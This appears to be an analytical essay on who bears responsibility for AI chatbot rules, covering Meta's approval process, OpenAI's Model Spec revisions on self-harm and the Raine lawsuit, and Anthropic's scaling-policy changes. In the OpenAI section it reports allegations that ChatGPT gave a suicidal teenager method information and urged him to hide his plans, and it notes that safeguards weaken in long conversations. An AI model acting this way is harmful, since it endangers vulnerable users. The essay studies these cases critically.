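Meta's reviewers may also have had the wrong habits for this job. Social media companies have years of practice deciding which user posts to leave up. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, pointed out to Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it. A reviewer used to deciding whether to delete users' posts might approve a sentence that the company itself should never write.

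### A score for each approver

If several people approved a rule, it is natural to ask how responsible each of them is. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure based on how close a person's choice came to being decisive. Take a person who helped to cause an outcome, and find the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before the outcome depended on hers. Call this number *k*. Then:

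**Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)**

If the outcome already depended on her choice, *k* is 0 and she scores 1. Someone whose choice was not a cause scores 0. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won by 11 votes to 0. Five of the other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the six voters on the winning side would have scored 1.

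Now suppose a panel of five people votes on a rule for a chatbot.

| Approvals required | Approvals given | k | Score of each approver | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

When three approvals are enough and all five panel members approve, any one member's vote would matter only if two others had refused. When exactly three approve, each of their votes is decisive, and the two members who refused score 0. When the panel needs all five approvals, any member could have stopped the rule by refusing.

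The scores need not add up to one, because they are not shares of a fixed amount of responsibility. If each of Meta's departments had a veto, each scored 1, and adding another department would not have lowered anyone's score. The formula likewise gives each member of the five-veto panel a score of 1, even if a member feels only one-fifth responsible.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), by contrast, defines a group's blameworthiness and then divides it among the members. If the shares must add up to the group's total, five members in identical positions each get a fifth, even if any one of them could have stopped the rule. A company could then shrink everyone's share by adding approvers. This is a good reason to prefer Chockler and Halpern's scores for an approval process with vetoes.

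But their formula also has an odd result. Suppose three members have approved the rule, which is enough to pass it. If a fourth also approves, each of the first three members' scores drops from 1 to 1/2, and it is hard to believe that they are less to blame because she joined them. Kutz would still hold all four accountable, since each intentionally took part.

Chockler and Halpern can reply that they treat blame separately. Their degree of blame is, roughly, the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she believes. Suppose a member votes to approve without knowing how the others will vote. She thinks it equally likely that all five members, including her, will approve or that exactly three will. Her degree of responsibility would be 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so her degree of blame is the average, 2/3, however the others actually vote. This is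 closer to ordinary moral judgement, because she has done the same thing either way.

But the measure can lower an approver's blame because she was careless. If she did not read the rule and thought it had only a one in ten chance of being harmful, her degree of blame falls to about 0.07. Thompson would not accept negligent ignorance as an excuse, and anyone who applies the measure to approvers should use the beliefs the approvers would have had if they had read what they signed.

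### When diffusion is unavoidable

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a company that wants exactly one person to be responsible for each outcome of an approval process has few ways to avoid having two or more. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she could have prevented it whatever the others did. They use *diffusion of responsibility* to mean that at least two people are responsible for the same outcome. Psychologists use the phrase for a tendency to feel or take less responsibility because others share it, but here it describes only the procedure.

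Naumov and Tao illustrate diffusion with a US bill that fails because the president vetoes it and Congress does not override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, so each is responsible for its failure and can blame the other.

According to their main theorem, any procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the process always reaches one person who can choose any possible outcome. If only two people are involved, one of them must have that power from the start. The proof assumes that people act in turn and know what the others have already done, so it does not cover secret ballots. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. But by their test nobody is responsible for the result, because no single voter could have been sure of stopping it.

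The panel of five can have either problem. If all five must approve, every member could have blocked the rule, so there is diffusion. If three approvals are enough and the members vote at the same time, none of them could have been certain of blocking it. Nobody is then responsible by Naumov and Tao's test, even if exactly three members approved and each of those three scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Naumov and Tao's stricter test seems too lenient here, because a member who cast a decisive vote for a harmful rule has a poor excuse in saying she couldn't be sure of stopping it.

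Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, examine what happens when each person acts once, in a fixed order. In one example, a dance team of a woman and two men will be disqualified unless the woman and at least one man wear the same colour. If all three choose at once and neither man matches the woman, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does.

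So the order of approval can matter, but it cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that already exists when everyone acts at once. If every department has a veto over a rule, they all share responsibility for it whether the ethicist signs first or last. With five approvers, someone can check a procedure for such problems by listing the possibilities, but for large groups there may be no practical way to check, because Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient general method exists.

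When a safeguard is subject to vetoes, however, nobody may be responsible for its absence. Jiang and Naumov describe American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support him. Neither can save him alone, so if the board refuses, nobody is responsible for the execution by Jiang and Naumov's test. A company creates the same gap in responsibility if it requires four departments to agree before it adds parental controls, since no department can guarantee the controls by itself. If the employee's message about the "Mark decision" is accurate, Meta had no such gap, because one man could make the decision alone.

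Companies still have good reason to let each of several people veto a rule. This makes it harder to assign blame afterwards, but it is safer than relying on one person whose mistake nobody can correct. A company can keep the vetoes and also make one named person responsible for judging every passage about children. Everyone, including that person, then knows whose judgment the others are relying on.

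### Knowledge, expertise and the agenda

A count of votes leaves out what each person knew, which is part of Beckers's formal definition of responsibility. An engineer who was told that the passage was a placeholder gets the same score as a child-safety specialist who knew exactly how chatbots would use it.

Expertise affects blame partly because it affects what a person should have noticed, but it can also affect how others vote. Suppose three approvals are enough, all five members approve, and the other four would have followed the ethicist if she had refused. Her vote was then decisive, so she scores 1 instead of 1/3. The formula can account for this only if the person using it knows who was following whom, which a page of signatures does not record.

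Some of the most influential people may not vote at all. Somebody drafted the passage, and somebody decided to ask the departments to approve more than 200 pages as one document. If there would have been nothing to approve without the draft, the drafter also scores 1, provided that whoever does the scoring includes her. An executive who asks for rules that are "less restrictive than proposed" can influence every later vote without casting one. If he also frames the discussion around "non-censorship", only colleagues who want a limit have to argue their case.

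### Whether the company is responsible instead

Perhaps the responsible agent is Meta itself rather than any individual. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea behind this reply in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that an organised group can form judgements that are not simply its members' judgements added together. Suppose three people assess a chatbot rule, and their company approves it only if it is lawful, harmless and useful.

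| | Lawful? | Harmless? | Useful? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Child-safety specialist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Product manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company goes by the majority on each of the three questions, it will approve a rule that every assessor would reject. List and Pettit think that a group that makes judgements in an organised way and acts on them is an agent in its own right. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand what is at stake, and has control over what it does. Meta seems to meet these conditions. It employed people to judge these questions, had a procedure for approving rules, and removed the passage within weeks once it wanted to.

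This view has a clear advantage when an organisation does harm through a bad procedure and no individual did much wrong. Someone still has to compensate the victims and repair the procedure, and the company can do both. Critics object that a company cannot feel guilt and pays its fines with shareholders' money. List and Pettit can answer that a company can recognise a fault and change how it works, which is much of what we want from a guilty person. This answer works well for forward-looking responsibility but less well for blame, since the people who made the decision may feel none of it.

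A group's members can still be responsible for their own part in what the group does, and List and Pettit do not claim that the group's responsibility relieves them of theirs. The company and its approvers do not have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them, and neither do the five members of the panel. Meta could be fully responsible for its rules, and so could each person who knowingly approved the passage and had the power to block it.

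The three assessors in the table have an excuse, because each gave an honest opinion and none supported the rule. Most of the fault lies with whoever decided to count the answers that way. It is not clear that Meta's approvers have the same excuse, because the document lists them as having approved the standards themselves. When Stone called the passage "erroneous", he spoke for the company and did not say whose error it was.

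That question would be easier to answer if the approval form had each approver write down which pages she had read and what she had checked them for. If a lawyer had written "legal risk only" beside her name, the next person to sign would have known that somebody still had to ask whether a chatbot should talk to a child that way.

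## ChatGPT's rules on self-harm: small changes and a lawsuit against employees

Unlike Meta, OpenAI publishes its chatbot's rules, in the Model Spec, so anyone can compare one version with the next. Lawyers for Matthew and Maria Raine did so after the couple's 16-year-old son Adam, who had been talking to ChatGPT for months, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In October 2025 the Raines amended their lawsuit against OpenAI to allege that the company had twice weakened its rules on self-harm before Adam died. The defendants include ten employees whose names the Raines do not know.

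Unlike Meta, which disowned its passage about children, OpenAI has never disowned its rules on self-harm, and a thoughtful person could defend each revision. The case therefore tests how responsible someone is for one reasonable-looking change in a series that may have ended badly.

### From refusal to support

In July 2022 OpenAI gave the people who wrote and graded sample answers a page on "inappropriate content". The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the Raines' law firm, reproduces the page. It lists seven kinds of content, including hate, malware and self-harm, and prescribes a refusal such as "I can't answer that" for all of them. It defines self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders.

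The Raines allege that this page required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The wording is narrower. It covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a girl who writes that she wants to die has not asked for any. Graders may have applied the rule to her anyway, since refusing was the safe choice. OpenAI gave them no separate instruction for someone in her position, and the page does not mention a helpline.

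OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The *Model Spec* (2024) separates rules, which neither users nor businesses can override, from defaults, which they can. One of the rules is that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and an example under it shows the model refusing to give advice on suicide. A default on mental health instructs the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and says it "should not change or quit the conversation".

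OpenAI added guidance for a person in distress and dropped the instruction to refuse the whole category. It also dropped the word "depicts", so the ban no longer covered a novelist who wanted a scene about self-harm. ChatGPT still had to refuse anyone who wanted help harming themselves.

According to the complaint, engagement became "the primary directive" in May 2024, and the ban on encouraging self-harm came second. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the plaintiffs' case for the press, describes the two instructions the same way. But OpenAI had ranked the ban first, since it was a rule and staying in the conversation was only a default. A model can fail to learn such a ranking.

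The Raines also treat 8 May as the day OpenAI reprogrammed ChatGPT. But OpenAI wrote in the same document that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although it had based parts on guidance already in use. The supportive approach may therefore have reached ChatGPT before or after May 2024. If it came before, OpenAI made the change quietly and outsiders cannot date it.

### "Should not" becomes "should never"

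OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated 12 February, repeats the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm word for word and gives it its own section. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the ban, as before. OpenAI added that the model should tell users they are not alone, and should always advise seeking immediate help if someone is in imminent danger.

OpenAI also moved the ban. In 2024 it was under "information hazards", next to chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 OpenAI put information hazards under "disallowed content" and self-harm under "Take extra care in risky situations". The Raines allege that OpenAI removed self-harm from the disallowed category and so permitted ChatGPT to engage with it. They are roughly right about the heading, but the ban still applied in full under the new one. *News Alert* goes further and claims that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to taking care and trying to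 prevent imminent harm. Those phrases come from the section's title and a neighbouring rule, and the ban itself appears further down the same section.

The complaint acknowledges the surviving ban in one paragraph. Elsewhere it makes three claims about the refusal rule that cannot all be true, although lawyers may plead alternatives. One passage says the rule ended in May 2024, another says it ended in February 2025, and a third alleges that the Model Spec still commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests.

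The Raines have a better case about the passage on mental health, which OpenAI made much longer. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the model "should not" change or quit the conversation, and in 2025 it changed this to "should never". OpenAI also gave examples of wrong answers to a user who says he might kill himself. In one, the model changes the subject. In another, it says that it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives the number of a suicide helpline. OpenAI therefore counted quickly referring the user to human help as a mistake. Neither this passage nor the one on self-harm limits how long such a conversation should last or covers a user who comes back to the subject every night.

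### The versions after Adam's death

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes four later revisions that bear on the subject.

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Replaced the old style of refusal with "safe completion", which aims at more helpful answers near a safety limit |
| 27 October 2025 | Extended the self-harm section to delusions and mania, and added a section against language that isolates users or makes them emotionally reliant |
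| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarified what kind of relationship the model may have with teenagers |

Under the December principles, the model should refuse to take part in a teenager's self-harm or in any effort to conceal harm. When it detects a credible risk, it should intervene early and encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*.

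These principles tighten the limit for teenagers without restoring the flat refusal that the Raines want. ChatGPT should still talk to a suicidal 16-year-old, but also try to involve other people. That addresses one of the worst allegations in the complaint, that ChatGPT urged Adam to keep his intentions from his family. The later improvement shows that OpenAI could have written a better text, but it does not prove that the earlier one was negligent.

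### How OpenAI writes the Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments approve each update. OpenAI says much of the drafting consists of putting existing decisions about behaviour and safety into simpler language, so the person who wrote "never" may have been summarising someone else's policy.

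A new sentence in the Model Spec changes ChatGPT only through training. In 2024, OpenAI intended the document to guide the researchers and data labellers who do that training. OpenAI now says it usually writes the document up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It says the models may depart from the document for longer because training can lag behind an update, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can never cover every situation, and because a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

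This weakens one of the Raines' arguments about cause. They allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, and link the rise to the February revision. But OpenAI may not yet have trained his version of ChatGPT on the new wording, and a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more in any case.

The Model Spec is public, but it can change without most users noticing. Nobody has to read or accept it before using ChatGPT, and a user who gets a different kind of answer cannot tell why. OpenAI revised the document at least six times between May 2024 and August 2026. A program that compares two versions will highlight the change from "not" to "never". But it will show a passage that has moved as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, and the reader has to work out whether it has become stronger or weaker.

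OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change, because the company has to make any change explicit. This is true for researchers and lawyers, and it is an advantage over Meta's practice. But the February revision most affected users in distress and their families, who had no reason to look at the rules, so the change was still a quiet one for them even though OpenAI made it in public.

### The claims against employees

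The Raines first sued on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, validated his plans and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that this triggered no intervention. If the allegations about the conversations are true, ChatGPT broke the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm that OpenAI had published in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI can cite that ban, but it had also instructed ChatGPT to keep talking, which the Raines can cite against it.

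Paragraph 23 of the complaint accuses "John Doe Employees 1-10", whom it describes as current or former executives, officers, managers and engineers. California lets plaintiffs sue people under invented names and substitute the real ones later, so the lawyers may not have ten particular people in mind. The paragraph mainly accuses these employees of taking part in, directing or authorising decisions to bypass safety testing and release GPT-4o too early. The Raines also allege that the employees overrode advice to delay the launch "and/or deprioritized suicide-prevention safeguards in favor of engagement-driven features". Only the allegation about safeguards could apply to someone who wrote the Model Spec, which the paragraph does not mention.

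The phrase "participated in, directed, and/or authorized" covers people with very different degrees of blame. A tester who had a week to do a month's work participated, and so did the executive who set the deadline. Under Thompson's approach, a court or an inquiry would have to ask what each caused, what each knew, and what else each could have done. The tester might have a good answer if she reported what she did not have time to test.

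Even the facts about the testing are in dispute. Citing press reports, the Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers working on the model from early March to late June 2024. Both accounts could be accurate. The outside testing began about ten weeks before the 13 May launch and continued for about six weeks after it, but those dates don't show how long OpenAI's own staff had for the final checks.

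Two of the seven claims are for strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. The Raines bring both against all the defendants, but courts usually apply strict liability to businesses that make or sell a product, so the negligence claims are a greater risk to an engineer. If she were found liable, OpenAI might still have to cover her losses, because California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by following directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the directions were unlawful.

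### OpenAI's answer and the state of the cases

*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI has denied the Raines' allegations. In its answer to the court in November 2025, reported by NBC News, the company argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards.

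The hundred referrals would count in OpenAI's favour, but ChatGPT could have made them and also helped the Raines' son plan his suicide, as his parents allege. OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use may have some force in court, but it is a poor moral defence, because a company whose product helps teenagers with homework should expect that some of them will be unhappy and won't have asked their parents' permission.

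The Raines' suit is now part of a larger proceeding. Lawyers asked in November 2025 to have the California cases against OpenAI handled together, and the court held a hearing on 30 January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight cases in that request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in February. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that coordination does not address the merits. By early October 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether OpenAI is liable in any of the twelve.

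National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists legal questions that the court may have to settle first. One is whether ChatGPT is a product, since OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings and product liability does not normally cover services. Others are whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and whether OpenAI can use the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

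Other suits are continuing. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a case over a man who killed his mother and himself, although a related case was already before the state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In July another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, sued over his suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

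### Longer conversations or kinder ones

The Raines argue that OpenAI dropped the refusal because refusals cut conversations short and the company wanted long ones. The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI published the first Model Spec days before launching a model with a warmer manner and, for many users, a memory of earlier chats. But the Raines have not yet produced a document that shows the motive. They allege "on information and belief" that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024, which means they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. They also quote the company's aim of "maximizing users' autonomy" but omit its condition, "to the extent it is safe and feasible".

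OpenAI's explanation is that a supportive answer is better for the user. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that ChatGPT can give people space to process their feelings and guide them towards friends, family or a professional. A bare "I can't answer that" gives a suicidal person no help and may feel like another rejection.

Staff may have had both motives. A manager who wanted longer conversations and an adviser who wanted kinder ones could have approved the same sentence. They would have disagreed about when ChatGPT should refer a user to someone else, because a referral is often good for the user but always ends the session. The 2025 text is weakest on this point. That does not prove a commercial motive, but staff messages about that passage would be the best evidence of one, if they are disclosed in the lawsuit.

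### What clinicians know about refusing to talk

Most of the relevant research concerns people, not chatbots, and it strongly favours talking about suicide. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State and randomly chose which of them would get questions about suicide. Those students were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than the others. So the subject does not seem to be dangerous, and a rule that forbade every mention of it would have little clinical support.

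Information about suicide methods is different. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined studies of news coverage and found that when reports named the method a celebrity had used, deaths by that method rose by about 30 per cent. The data are observational, but they agree with long experience in suicide prevention, which shows that making methods harder to access saves lives. Neither the Raines nor OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT should refuse to give such information.

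Clinicians disagree more about whether a machine should keep a suicidal person talking. According to the complaint, a group of them published an open letter in September 2025 recommending that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts with an immediate message. The message would tell users that ChatGPT is not human and cannot give the support they need, and would direct them to someone they trust or to a helpline. OpenAI had marked a very similar answer as a mistake seven months earlier.

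The letter's caution is reasonable. The evidence for talking comes from researchers, clinicians and trained counsellors, who can judge how serious the risk is and call for help. A crisis-line counsellor may stay on the phone for as long as it takes, but she can also send an ambulance, and she does not become the caller's closest companion for half a year. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use, but even then a chatbot's mistakes would matter most for the heaviest users.

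The evidence best supports a rule that the model should refuse all help with methods, respond warmly and soon try to involve another person. OpenAI's 2024 text came fairly close to this. In the 2025 version, OpenAI moved away from it by telling the model never to leave and treating a quick referral as an error. The company moved back towards it for teenagers in the December principles.

### What one author could foresee

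If one person changed "should not" to "should never" in February 2025, she could say that the ban on enabling self-harm was still in place and that research supported a sympathetic response. She could also cite GPT-4o's score on tests for instructions about self-harm, which was 100 per cent according to the complaint.

Those tests apparently consisted of single questions. The Raines allege that the score fell to 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested GPT-4o on conversations with several turns. On the day they first sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It said it had learned this "over time" but did not say when. If the author already knew this in February, her revision was reckless.

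If she did not know, she should still have asked. An instruction never to leave a conversation makes long conversations more likely, so the person who writes it has a particular reason to find out how the model behaves in them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives an unsafe answer to one in 1,000 messages about self-harm. Over five such messages, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. Over 300 messages, it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the model also gets worse as the conversation goes on, and the rate rises to one in 200, the chance over 300 messages is about 78 per cent. She could have seen this risk without imagining Adam Raine, just by expecting some people to talk for a long time.

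She might answer that she was only translating a policy others had set. That is a fair excuse for the policy, but not for the word "never" if the policy did not contain it. Writers often make a rule stricter than its source because an absolute is easier to read, and they are responsible for that choice.

### Reasonable steps with an unreasonable sum

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a pure case of a bad series in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes a current through his body. It has a thousand settings above zero, and he cannot feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. Each step looks worth taking, yet in the end he is in such pain that he would give up all the money to return to the start. Quinn thought the man should decide in advance where to stop and keep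 to that decision, even though one more step would always look harmless.

Companies can make the same mistake if they compare each new rule only with the previous one. Quinn's advice suggests they could avoid this by deciding in advance what result they will not accept, such as a given rate of unsafe answers in long conversations, and testing every version against that limit.

OpenAI's revisions partly fit this pattern. OpenAI published only two before Adam's death, and each added some protections while removing others. Both kept the ban on enabling self-harm at full force, although *News Alert* presents a steady slide from "Refuse" to "Engage". The danger came more from how a few choices worked together, as in Uber's car, than from many small losses. An instruction to stay in the conversation is reasonable if the safeguards hold in long conversations, and safeguards that weaken over time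 matter less if most conversations are short.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He was thinking of many people acting at once, but people who act one after another do not all know the same things. Those who wrote the 2024 text could not have known what their successors would write nine months later, but the successors could read the 2024 text. Blame for failing to consider the combined effect of the changes should therefore fall more heavily on whoever makes the later ones. The first writer's main duty is to record why she chose "should not" and what she was relying on, so that the next person knows what a stronger word might break.

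### A duty to keep watching

An author who replaces a cautious rule with one that depends on a prediction owes it to the people who bear the risk to check whether the prediction is right. A doctor who changes a patient's dose arranges a test to see its effect, and a company that sells a drug has to keep collecting reports of side effects. The case for a similar duty here is strong, because the author knows better than most what her change was meant to achieve and what would show that it had failed.

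She may not be able to monitor the change herself, because she may have no access to users' conversations or may have moved to another team by the time anything goes wrong. If dozens of people worked on a revision, it would also be wasteful for all of them to monitor it. But before she agrees to the change, she can ask who will measure its effects and what result would lead the company to reverse it. If nobody has an answer, she has a good reason to withhold her approval. Her duty is to make sure somebody is monitoring the change, and when she leaves, that duty should pass to whoever takes over her job.

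OpenAI had the means to detect an update's unintended effects and reverse it. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. If the Raines are right about the 377 flagged messages, similar software was also detecting the danger in Adam's conversations. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has said that unless a company measures how its models behave, "intentions are ultimately just words" (GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* repeats the remark from TechCrunch).

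OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, and in March 2026 it released a set of tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec. Some users will reasonably object to a company that watches what they write about suicide. But a rule's author can check a revision without reading anyone's messages, by comparing how many long conversations the software flagged before and after the change. The Raines' lawyers will presumably want to know whether anyone at OpenAI asked for those two numbers in the spring of 2025.

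## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a designer who defends the change

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, published a long defence of the decision. He had helped to develop the idea behind the promise in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. OpenAI, by contrast, has not said who made a much smaller change to its rules, from "should not" to "should never". Since Karnofsky's part is clear, the dispute is about whether his reasons are good and what he owed to people who had relied on the promise.

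### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards had to prevent both misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without filters.

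Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safeguards required for their level. It said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It foresaw a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's AI was about to cause a global catastrophe. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

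The policy let Anthropic revise these rules with its board's approval, after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A careful reader therefore knew that the promise could change. But Anthropic drew attention to the promise itself, calling the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

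### A narrower security rule, eight days before a launch

Anthropic's early revisions kept the promise but changed some of the rules around it. In October 2024 the company admitted in its online version log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The admission was honest and the reason plausible, but a company that enforces its own deadlines can always extend one it misses.

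In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before it reached the one below. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states this openly and calls the old approach needlessly complex. But in the log on its website, Anthropic described the same revision as "minor updates" and mentioned only the replacement commitment.

The most disputed revision, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined by access rather than skill, as people who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first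 model under ASL-3. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* presented the launch under that standard as a precaution, because the company was not sure the model needed it.

Anthropic said it narrowed the rule because it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft of the model's weights. It also thought few employees could steal the weights.

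Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. If it covered much of the technical staff, the standard would also be weaker against criminals, who often break into a company by taking over an employee's access. He thought the timing suggested that Anthropic had not met the old standard, though he acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. He also credited Anthropic for its public log and thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

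A company learns a lot about a risk as a model nears completion, so a late revision may be an honest response to new evidence. But the last two weeks before a launch are also when the company gains most from a lower standard and outsiders have the least time to object. Anthropic published this change with a marked-up comparison and a reason, so it was only partly quiet. However, it called the change "a minor revision" and did not explain the timing.

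Earlier that year, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, had found a plainer case of a quiet change. Anthropic had taken several commitments to the Biden administration off its website without announcing the change. The company said it still stood by the commitments.

### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models.

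Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

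In the new policy, Anthropic gives a moral reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote openly about what had gone wrong. The company had expected its thresholds to mark clear moments of danger. But its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, although the results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that the strictest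 security standard it described was "currently not possible".

This was the most open of Anthropic's changes to the RSP. But in the announcement, Anthropic promises "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never uses the word "pause". A reader who did not know the old policy might not realise from the post that Anthropic had withdrawn its most notable promise. The company was more direct with Business Insider, confirming, according to Firstpost, that it would no longer abide by the commitment. In April it added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, although it did not need a policy to do so.

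### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky (2026) argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a public commitment works well when it sets a goal that is hard but achievable. ASL-3 was partly a success of this kind. Many departments had to cooperate to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with weapons, and he believes they would not have managed it without the RSP. The next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to achieve that without a pause, possibly for years, or something close to one.

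He also says that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop, so they were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, also notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this incentive could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

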